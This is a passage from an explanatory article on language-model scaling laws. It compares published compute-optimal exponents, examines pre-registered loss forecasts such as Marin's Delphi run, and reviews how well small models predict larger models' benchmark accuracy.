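The choice of method alone moves the exponent from 0.46 to 0.70. The figure of 0.80 comes from a fit to checkpoints after 120 billion tokens. The largest Gemstones model has 2 billion parameters, so by that point every model has seen at least 60 tokens per parameter. The fit therefore includes no runs near the best ratio and only extrapolates to it.

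McLeish and colleagues also compared fits to just five of DeepMind's models and five Gemstones models of similar size and shape, trained on nearly the same numbers of tokens. The exponent for DeepMind's data rose from 0.51 with all the runs to 0.61 with the matching ones, while the exponent for Gemstones fell from 0.70 to 0.63. Five models per suite is very few, but much of the apparent disagreement may come from which runs each group trained.

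Model shape complicates the question further. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's proportions hardly affect its loss, but in Gemstones, deep and narrow models reached a lower loss for the same FLOP, while shallow and wide ones reached a given loss in fewer hours of computing. The wide models may have trained faster because of how the team divided the work among chips. Two models with the same N and D can therefore have different losses, and a developer that pays for computing by the hour may prefer a different model from one that wants to minimize FLOP.

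### What holds across datasets

Open Athena has collected published exponents from many groups. Besides DeepSeek's, they include estimates for ordinary text transformers from the Allen Institute's OLMo project, researchers working on xLSTM (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), and a Meta study of models trained on text, images and video. The table uses these and the earlier results to show how much a developer with 100 times the compute should increase model size and data.

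| Study | Training text | Exponent | Growth of model | Growth of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, corrected | WebText2 | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP | MassiveText | 0.49 | 9.5 times | 10 times |
| Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Porian and colleagues | OpenWebText2 | 0.52 | 11 times | 9 times |
| DeepSeek | Own data, early | 0.45 | 8 times | 13 times |
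| DeepSeek | Own data, later | 0.52 | 11 times | 9 times |
| DeepSeek | OpenWebText2 | 0.58 | 14 times | 7 times |
| OLMo | Web text | 0.46 | 8 times | 12 times |
| xLSTM researchers | Web text | 0.58 | 14 times | 7 times |
| Meta, multimodal study | Text part of a mixed dataset | 0.47 | 9 times | 11 times |

Every estimate in the table except OpenAI's has both the model and the dataset growing at least sevenfold. These groups used different text and code, and some of them compete with DeepMind, so their agreement is good support for DeepMind's main advice. The support is somewhat weaker than the number of rows suggests, because most of the groups used DeepMind's IsoFLOP method.

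The rough balance applies to transformers that predict text, but other kinds of model can be far from it. Open Athena lists 0.37 for images, 0.37 for mixed audio and text, and 0.78 for a protein model that fills in hidden parts of a sequence. Architecture also seems to matter. The OLMo project got 0.46 for its transformer, 0.49 for a hybrid that replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones, and 0.55 for a fully recurrent model.

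The exact exponent depends on the dataset and the training recipe, and small differences become large over a long extrapolation. Over a 3,800-fold increase in compute, like Meta's for Llama 3, exponents of 0.45 and 0.58 give model sizes that differ almost threefold, even if the two lines start at the same point. The recommended number of tokens per parameter differs about eightfold.

The ratio also depends on the equation that researchers choose to fit. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, added one exponent, k, to the Chinchilla equation:

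L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the usual equation, in which the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues found that, in real runs, increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate improvements. On their own runs, the new equation cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

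The formula for the best split doesn't change, because the split that minimizes the sum inside the brackets also minimizes its kth power. But A, B, α and β take different values when researchers fit them together with k. At frontier budgets, the best tokens-per-parameter ratios calculated from the two fits differ 100-fold, which means a tenfold difference in model size. Videau and colleagues report that their version matches the measured best ratios more closely, but no one has measured those ratios at budgets where the two fits differ that much.

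No single exponent holds for every dataset and recipe, but much of the variation has causes that researchers can find and remove. As Porian and colleagues corrected one fault after another, the exponents on two quite different datasets fell from about 0.85 to about 0.5 and never differed by more than 0.03. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, since the same Gemstones checkpoints gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.70, which can't both be right. The rest may reflect real differences between datasets and recipes. Such differences don't rule out a scaling law, because a law can still make predictions for a given dataset and recipe once researchers have measured the exponent for that combination.

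This defence of the law limits what outsiders can check. If the exponent has to be measured separately for each recipe, nobody can confirm or refute a developer's figure by training on other text with other settings. The open studies still showed that OpenAI's 0.73 was wrong, because it was far outside the range that careful experiments on text produce. They could not show that a developer's figure of 0.47, measured on its own data, should be 0.53.

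## Forecasts made before the large run

Researchers can test a scaling law by using it to forecast a larger run with the same recipe, even if they have to measure the exponents again for every dataset and recipe. OpenAI said it had done this for GPT-4. An academic group and the Marin project have since published their own predictions, with far more of the supporting data.

### Whether the date matters

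Philosophers call it prediction when a theory gets a result right in advance, and accommodation when someone builds the theory to fit a known result. They disagree about whether prediction is stronger evidence for the theory. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), held that support depends only on the relation between theory and data, not on when someone thought of the theory. Suppose one team fits a loss curve to seven runs, while another fits the same curve to the six smaller ones and then finds that the seventh lies on it. Both teams now have the same curve and the same seven points, so it is hard to see how one team could have better support for the curve than the other.

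Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober replied in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that the date of a forecast can be evidence of how a team chose its curve. Anyone who fits a curve after seeing all the data can keep adding terms until it follows the random noise as well as the trend. Such a curve is overfitted and will probably miss new points. A team that hasn't seen the seventh run can't fit that run's noise, so a successful forecast is evidence that it did not overfit. But this advantage is indirect. If we know that a team that saw all the data guarded against overfitting, for instance by penalising every extra constant in its equation, its curve may deserve as much trust, or more, since it used more data.

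In Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, from *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the date of a forecast also matters only indirectly. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and would very probably have failed if it were false. Forecasting that a larger model will have a lower loss is barely a test, because almost any curve implies it. By contrast, if a wrong curve's error were equally likely to fall anywhere from −3% to +3%, the curve would come within 0.2% of the result only one time in fifteen. But if a developer tried ten unrelated wrong curves and published only the closest, that curve would have about a 50% chance of being within 0.2%.

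Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that an analyst has a lot of freedom when fitting a scaling law, so overfitting can be a risk even though scaling laws have few constants. In four published sets of runs, including Delphi's and Llama 3's, they looked for equations that fit at least as well as the one DeepMind's fitting method returned. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, these equations gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread arose because the standard search had not reached the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two equations that were both within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of about 75.

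Keynes's argument seems right for a reader who has all the runs and can fit other curves to them. OpenAI's readers have neither the runs nor the curves, so they have to rely heavily on the date of the forecast. The date matters less for an open project, because a reader can leave out the large run, refit the small ones in several ways and see how many of the fits would have predicted the large run's result.

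### Predicting overtrained models

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. They mainly wanted to know whether scaling laws still work for overtrained models. They varied the number of tokens per parameter, M, from 5 to 640, and rewrote the Chinchilla equation in terms of M and compute, assuming that α and β are equal:

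L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here η is half of α, and a and b are fitted constants, unrelated to the exponents for the best split. Changing M moves the curve up or down but does not change η. Plotted on logarithmic axes with the irreducible loss subtracted, the curves for different ratios should therefore be parallel lines, and in the experiments they roughly were.

The team estimated the four constants from five small runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained an 11-million-parameter model on 320 tokens per parameter. From this fit, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss. The large runs were the real test, because a good fit to the small runs would have been very weak evidence with four constants and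 only five points.

Gadre and colleagues say their experiments took 300 times less compute than the two runs they predicted. That figure compares the 1.4-billion-parameter run with all five small runs combined, which used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolation factor, which compares each predicted run with only the largest run in the fit, is about 370 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 280 for the other.

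These were predictions because the fit did not include the large runs, but they were not registered forecasts, and the team had already learned a good deal. It had first trained 435 other models, of up to 500 million parameters, to find good configurations. It dropped the inefficient ones, along with a group between 5.2 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that fell below the trend. It also searched for good settings for the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models at 20 tokens per parameter, and saw that the trend from its four chosen small models extended to the two larger models' losses on another mix of text. The prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is therefore closer to fitting known results than the one for the overtrained model, since the team did no tuning at 640 tokens per parameter. The 300-fold saving excludes the compute used for the 435 search runs.

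Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the equation's trend. For models trained on C4, a collection of English web text, the equation often predicted loss on computer code poorly. Oddly, the same models' loss on German was predictable.

The team also predicted the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks, by fitting

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants and L is the loss. The 17 tasks came from a list of 46, and the team kept those on which some 154-million-parameter model had scored at least 10 points above chance. For this fit it added a 1.4-billion-parameter run, which raised the compute about elevenfold and reduced the saving to a factor of 20. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset, the predicted average error was off by only 0.05% of its value. That is the best of three results, as the same prediction was off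 by 0.14% with C4 and 2.94% with RefinedWeb. For the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model it was off by 3.6%. Without the added run, the 0.05% would have been 10.64%.

The predictions were also much less accurate on some individual tasks than on average. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, they were off by 26% to 82%.

### The Delphi forecast

Marin's Delphi project consists of a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full model configuration, a suite of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. The recipe matters for the forecast because it sets the large run's hyperparameters in advance. If Marin had tuned its largest model by hand, a good or bad result might have come from the tuning or from settings that the small models never used.

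Much of the recipe follows a method from Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. They worked at Apple and extended maximal update parameterization, the method that reduced the scatter in the Cerebras-GPT results, to cover more than a model's width. Marin adds a correction for the length of the run. It multiplies the learning rate by

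(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor is about 0.19. In every run the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training and falls in a straight line to zero over the last 20%. The schedule therefore always matches the length of the run, unlike OpenAI's fixed warm-up of 2020.

In *Meta Models*, an outside reanalysis of public training records, Li and Liu (2026) count 88 runs in the suite. Marin fitted its forecast to 81 of them, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The seven it held out were three random seeds each at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and one run at 10²³. The 81 smaller runs cover a wide range of model sizes. According to marin-community, one of the runs at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter.

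The largest model has 25 billion parameters, and Marin lists 628 billion training tokens for it, or about 25 per parameter. Marin registered a forecast of the model's final loss, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The run used 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, which Marin rounds to 300. Gadre and colleagues make a different comparison. If only ten of Marin's 81 small runs were at the top budget, those ten would have used 3% of the compute of the forecast run, so the total saving would have been much smaller than 300-fold. Marin also ran a hyperparameter sweep of 3,737 small models.

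The 0.2% error looks less remarkable alongside the results for the other held-out runs. Li and Liu report that the Delphi team's forecast had a mean error of 0.0182 over all seven. Marin expected a loss of 2.252 from a later run with the same compute as the largest of these, so 0.0182 is probably about 0.7% or 0.8% of the loss. If so, the forecast was less accurate for some of the test runs at 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP than for the largest, at 10²³, even though the smaller ones were closer in compute to the small runs used to fit the curve. In that case, its accuracy at 10²³ was probably partly luck. Still, an average error below 1% is good. A plain fit of the Chinchilla equation to the same small runs had a mean error of 0.149, about eight times as large.

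Marin limits the forecast to compute-optimal training, so the result does not apply to the heavily overtrained models that companies often release. The training text is mostly English, and the models have had no instruction tuning or safety training. Within those limits, good settings seem to carry over from one small run to another. The sweep covered 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length, with seven optimizer settings varied in each. Li and Liu gave a general-purpose statistical model the results from 23 combinations and had it rank the settings in the remaining one. On average, its ranking had a correlation of 0.967 with the actual ranking.

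Marin trained an earlier model with 32 billion parameters by scaling up a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. According to the project's retrospective, training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, except that the loss had many more sudden spikes than at 8 billion parameters or in trials at 70 billion. A smooth curve through the final losses of small runs does not predict these spikes. A forecast of final loss assumes that the large run stays stable, and the Delphi result partly tests that assumption.

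### An error of 0.2%, measured in compute

A percentage error in the loss is easier to interpret when converted into compute. If the loss is Af^(−b) + E, where f is compute, then for small changes

ΔL/L ≈ −b × (L − E)/L × Δf/f

On the Cerebras-GPT curve at 10²³ FLOP, the loss L is 1.469, the constant term E is 0.507 and the exponent b is 0.0737, so each 1% of extra compute lowers the loss by about 0.048%. Marin's 0.2% forecast error is therefore about as large as the error from using the exact curve with a compute figure that is off by 4%. On the same curve, the 0.7% error of Gadre and colleagues corresponds to about 14% of the compute of their 6.9-billion-parameter run.

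Converting the loss error to compute depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which is the hardest constant to estimate. The corrected Chinchilla constants put it at 1.82 and give a total loss of 2.03 at 10²³ FLOP with the best split between model size and data. Extra compute can reduce only the remaining tenth or so of the total, so a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 11% in compute. Neither curve comes from Marin's data, so 4% to 11% is only a rough range. But even 11% is small when equally good fits to small runs can differ 14-fold or more.

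The table shows three simple forecasts for 10²³ FLOP that take almost no effort to make. They use only runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which are assumed to follow the Cerebras-GPT curve exactly. On that curve, the correct forecast is a loss of 1.469.

| Forecast | Predicted loss | Error | Compute at which the curve gives that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same loss as at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.984 | +35% | 3 × 10²⁰ |
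| Straight line on logarithmic axes through the smallest and largest budgets | 1.424 | −3.1% | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI's exponent of 0.050, starting from 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.484 | +1.0% | 8.2 × 10²² |

Extrapolating a straight line predicts the loss to within about 3%, which is equivalent to an error of nearly a factor of two in compute. OpenAI's 2020 exponent does better, but partly by luck, because the slope of a loss curve with a floor changes with scale. Marin's error was about a fifth of the smallest error from these simple methods and a fifteenth of the straight line's. Its forecast was clearly better than guesswork, but most of the drop in loss over this range is easy to predict, so accuracy to "a few percent" is little evidence of forecasting skill.

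Simple methods can also do worse on real runs than in this table. The plain Chinchilla fit to Delphi's small runs, with its mean error of 0.149, was off by roughly 6%.

Other researchers have forecast loss with similar accuracy for transformers trained on records of particle collisions (*Predict before you train*, 2026). They fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models with up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 110 times as much. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Marin's, because the loss measures something else and has a different floor. But the result makes it less likely that accurate forecasts depend on something peculiar to language.

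### A run that beat its forecast

In the spring of 2026, Marin forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time, and was trained with 10²³ FLOP, the same as Delphi's largest run. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) carries the announcement by Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who helps lead Marin. The project registered a loss of 2.252 before the launch, and the finished run reached a lower one.

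A loss below the forecast is good news about the model, but in a test of whether loss is predictable it is as much an error as a loss above the forecast, and the size of the error matters. Each 0.01 below 2.252 is about 0.44% of the loss, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the compute on the Cerebras-GPT curve and 24% with the corrected Chinchilla constants. If the run finished 0.005 below its forecast, the forecast was about as good as Delphi's. If it finished 0.05 below, it reached the loss expected from at least 60% more compute, and the curve was considerably wrong.

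A miss in this direction could have several causes. The small runs may have been less well tuned than the large one, making the fitted curve too high at large budgets. The team may have improved something after fixing the forecast. Or the true curve may have been steeper than the fitted one. Marin could tell these apart by training a small model with the same settings as the final run and checking whether it falls on the old curve.

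Treating a beaten forecast as a success also creates a bad incentive, because a team can always beat a forecast by making it cautious. Registering a range instead of a single number would help, since a result below the range would count as a failure too. People who use forecasts to prepare for dangerous abilities should worry more about models that exceed expectations than about models that disappoint, because a developer that expected a weaker model may have prepared too little.

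### What outsiders can inspect

The table compares the GPT-4 forecast with the two open cases for which the most supporting material is public.

| | GPT-4 | Gadre and colleagues | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast date | Shortly after the run began, according to OpenAI, which published it with the result | No registered forecast | Before the result, according to Marin |
| Fit data | A graph without compute figures | All results | Data behind every graph, with links to the run logs |
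| Recipe | Withheld | Described in full | Published as code |
| Failed attempts | Unknown | Search over 435 models described | Many in public logs, but the model cards give no count |
| Final loss | A point on a graph, measured on private code | Published | Published, and anyone can measure the released model |

Outsiders can inspect Delphi's fit data, recipe and final loss, but for GPT-4 they can only read an approximate loss off the graph.

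The date of a forecast is harder to verify. A dated public file that the project can't quietly change is enough to show that the forecast was pre-registered, but a statement made afterwards is not. It also matters how much of the run the forecasters had already seen. When Li and Liu gave their statistical model the first 20% of each held-out Delphi run, its average error on the rest of the loss curve fell by 56%, although the error fell in only four of the seven runs. OpenAI says it used no partial results for GPT-4, but readers can't check this.

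A forecaster who registers a number but decides later how to score it still has some freedom in judging the result. In August 2026, Li and Liu froze their own prediction for a later, larger Marin run while it was in progress, but they acknowledge that they settled the scoring rules only after the first two new results had come in.

Failed attempts are the least visible item, even in open projects. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to their discussions and logs, and includes disappointing results. Three tests of adding cleaned-up text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site ended with "No major improvement compared to control". Another test found that maximal update parameterization was not worth using for scaling laws compared with Marin's own rules of thumb. Delphi later adopted a method derived from it, so its recipe was not the project's first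 choice. But the list is hand-curated and includes only experiments with at least one run or report, so it doesn't show how many recipes Marin abandoned before Delphi.

Training runs leave logs, but trying another curve on existing runs takes almost no effort and need not leave any record. Marin and OpenAI could each have fitted ten curves before choosing one, but with Marin's Delphi data, anyone can fit the other nine. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training on mathematical text, lets readers do a simple version of this. It fits a curve to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and compares it with held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Readers can move a slider to remove the largest of the small runs from the fit, which makes the predictions worse.

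## From loss to performance on tasks

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but even a loss forecast that accurate doesn't show whether the model will be able to answer science questions or write working code. To predict abilities, developers need to link training compute to test scores, and many do this in two steps. They first fit a curve that predicts how much probability a model will give to the correct answers on a test, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts this probability into accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

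### Why accuracy lags behind probability

Researchers usually express the probability of the correct answer as an answer loss by taking its negative logarithm and dividing by the answer's length in characters or bytes. This is like ordinary loss, but computed only on the text of the correct answer.

Accuracy can stay near chance for a long time while the loss on the answer falls. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the right answer to a question and 0.002 to a wrong one, while a larger model assigns them 0.010 and 0.015. The right answer has become ten times as likely, but both models still choose the wrong one. An even larger model that assigns them 0.05 and 0.03 gets the question right.

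Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted this curve to the MMLU exam questions:

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

L is the answer loss in bits per byte. At L = 2.0 the curve gives an accuracy of 26%, hardly better than the 25% from guessing among four options. Lowering L to 1.5 adds one percentage point, but lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 adds 37 percentage points. Someone who tracked only accuracy would see almost no progress in small models and then a sudden jump.

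Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. They found that the calculations that turn the probability of the right answer into accuracy progressively weaken the relationship between performance and scale. An important reason is that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change with scale too. They suggest that researchers may be able to fit scaling laws for these probabilities.

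### Llama 3 and the ARC Challenge

Meta used the two-step method to forecast how Llama 3 405B would do on the ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions from school exams. To predict the answer loss, it fitted a straight line relating that loss to compute (presumably on a logarithmic scale) for the compute-optimal models from its IsoFLOP experiments, which went up to 10²² FLOP.

Because models that small would cover only the lower part of the S-shaped curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the step from answer loss to accuracy. The largest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of the compute of Llama 3 405B, so this step needed much less extrapolation than the other. But Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and different training data, so the method assumes that two models with the same answer loss have about the same accuracy whatever they were trained on.

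Meta says its forecast extrapolates over four orders of magnitude and "only slightly underestimates" the model's final performance. The extrapolation factor was 3,800, or about three and a half orders of magnitude. Meta plots the forecast and the result on a graph but doesn't state the size of the error in the text.

This is a long extrapolation, but probably not a very demanding test. The finished chat versions of Llama 3 scored 83.4% on the ARC Challenge with 8 billion parameters, 94.8% with 70 billion and 96.9% with 405 billion. The forecast was for the 405-billion-parameter model before its later training stages, when its score may have been somewhat different. Still, an S-shaped curve flattens near 100%, so a moderate error in the predicted answer loss would change the predicted accuracy very little there. Meta reports the finished model's scores on many benchmarks but shows a forecast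 for only this one, so readers can't tell whether the ARC Challenge was typical.

### OLMo's model ladder

The Allen Institute's OLMo project offers much more for outsiders to check. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the institute announced the project in May 2023 and has released training data, code and evaluations as well as model checkpoints. The latest generation is Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025), which has an update called Olmo 3.1. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses models from this generation with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, downloaded in the autumn of 2026, including versions saved after each later stage of training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from within the main training run, sampling about 20 from the first trillion tokens of each model it studies, including Olmo 3 7B, to find out in what order abilities appear.

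Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the institute, tested the two-step method on the previous generation, OLMo 2. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under 1% of the compute of the two large models together. The predictions extrapolate to about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run.

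For each test, Bhagia and colleagues predicted the answer loss with the Chinchilla equation, which takes model size and the amount of training data as separate inputs. This matters because the large models were heavily overtrained, and an overtrained model can have the same training compute as a compute-optimal one. They fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. The table shows how far the predicted accuracy was from the actual accuracy.

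| Test | Subject | Questions | Error for 7B (points) | Error for 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings for a passage | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
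| ARC Easy | School science, easier questions | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | School science, harder questions | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The MMLU prediction is about as accurate as it could be, because a score near 50% on 14,042 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Across all eight tests, the average prediction error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger.

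The worst result was on the ARC Challenge, the test that Meta used to demonstrate the method. Both OLMo models scored more than 10 points higher than predicted, far beyond the sampling error of about 1.4 points. The constants published for each test suggest why. In the equation for the ARC Challenge, the exponent α for model size is 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. With such a high exponent, the equation predicts that growing a model from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters would lower the answer loss by only about 0.04 bits per byte. The exponent for ARC Easy is also high, at 0.66. Noise in the small runs probably produced fits that predicted too little improvement.

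Bhagia and colleagues found that noise gives some warning of such failures. The variation in answer loss over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model was strongly correlated with the error of the predicted accuracy (r = 0.82 for the 7B model). They had already left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their eight main tests because the results were noisy, so the average error across all the tests a developer might care about is probably higher than 4 points.

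They also tried replacing the answer loss with ordinary loss on C4 web text. For the 7B model, the prediction error on ARC Challenge fell from 10.4 points to 0.9. The average error also fell, but the errors on MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA rose. They still recommend the answer loss in general, partly because it did better on the two tests with the most questions. Either choice is reasonable, but nobody could know which would do better on ARC Challenge before testing the large models on it.

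The same ladder gave less accurate predictions for a 32-billion-parameter model. That model used nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run, but the errors on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points. Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's compute worsened the predictions more, raising the error on MMLU from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

These results all come from a format in which researchers compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. Exams for chatbots more often list the options and require a letter as the answer. Small models guess at random in that format, and both OLMo models did too until each model's accuracy rose sharply on all the tests at about the same time, after some 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B. Given the models' batch sizes, both jumps came at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about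 six times the compute of the largest ladder run. The ladder therefore contained no information about when the jump would come. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the final MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's.

The choice of format can also change the highest accuracy a model appears able to reach. The two fitted equations for MMLU imply that accuracy would never exceed about 77%, however large the model, because the answer loss has a floor of 0.45. The chat version of Llama 3 405B scores 87.3%, so the fitted ceiling is not a limit on what language models can learn. This score doesn't refute the fit, because the training and the test format were different.

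### Choosing between datasets

A developer choosing between training datasets needs to know which one will give a large model the higher score, not the exact score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict this. They prepared 25 datasets, some well-known collections and others filtered or mixed versions of these, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three random seeds for every combination and released all 1,050 models along with the data. The full runs used about 100 tokens per parameter. Below 1 billion parameters, they ran only one of the three seeds to the end and stopped the other two after a quarter of the compute budget.

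The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Rankings at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, were right about 80% of the time. A model of that size needs only about 2% of the compute of the largest one. This accuracy is useful, since guessing would be right half the time, but it still means choosing the worse dataset in about 60 pairs. Some of those mistakes probably matter little, because the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across random seeds, and many pairs may have been nearly tied.

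Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, all variations on the two-step method. For each dataset, they fitted curves to results from at least three model sizes and extrapolated to 1 billion parameters, then picked the dataset with the higher predicted score. None of the eight methods was more accurate than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same amount of compute.

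This result probably has a simpler explanation than a general failure of scaling laws. Ranking two datasets at one size gives the right order as long as their curves don't cross before the target size. A fitted law could reveal a crossing, but it has to estimate the slope of each curve from noisy scores, and the compute for several small models could have trained a single larger one. A method can therefore predict scores to within a few points and still not help in choosing between two datasets that differ by one point.

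The compute needed for useful rankings varied greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, small models gave consistently useful rankings with 0.001% of the target compute, while on BoolQ only checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves did better than chance. Scoring the small models by probabilities instead of accuracy helped on several tests. With this change, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to choose the better training data more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. That is about the compute needed to train a 10-million-parameter model. A model that small can't write working programs, but its results evidently give some indication of which data would teach a larger model to do so.

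### How many tasks are predictable?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Gadre and colleagues had data on 46 tasks but had predicted only the average score on 17 that small models could already do. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss for each of the 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to follow, or stayed flat before suddenly rising.

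They also found that the trend for a single task can depend on which text is used to measure loss. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text reversed which training set looked better. Fitting a single curve to models trained on different data may therefore mislead, though Meta's use of the answer loss may have reduced the problem.

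Ten of the tasks also appeared in DataDecide. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' older data but improved steadily in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide but did show one in the older data, which covered a wider range of losses. A task without a trend may therefore become predictable when someone trains better models or rewrites the questions.

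Researchers at Apple reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the intermediate step and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. A and α are fitted separately for each test. OpenAI's equation for GPT-4's programming ability has nearly the same form, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms over individual problems. The equation gives an S-shaped curve and assumes that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute.

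Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Errors on the twelve benchmarks averaged 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). In their comparison, two-step predictions had errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the predicted answer loss carried over into the predicted accuracy. An extended equation with separate terms for model size and data covered other ratios of tokens to parameters, and its error on held-out runs averaged 6.4% of the score.

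The two groups hardly disagree about facts. Lourie and colleagues counted results on 46 tasks, including some on which most models scored no better than chance. Their models had up to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on several datasets with many ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks, kept the recipe fixed, and left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above an amount of compute that differs by task. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance. Most tasks in a broad collection can scale irregularly even if a dozen well-chosen ones scale smoothly once models score clearly above chance.

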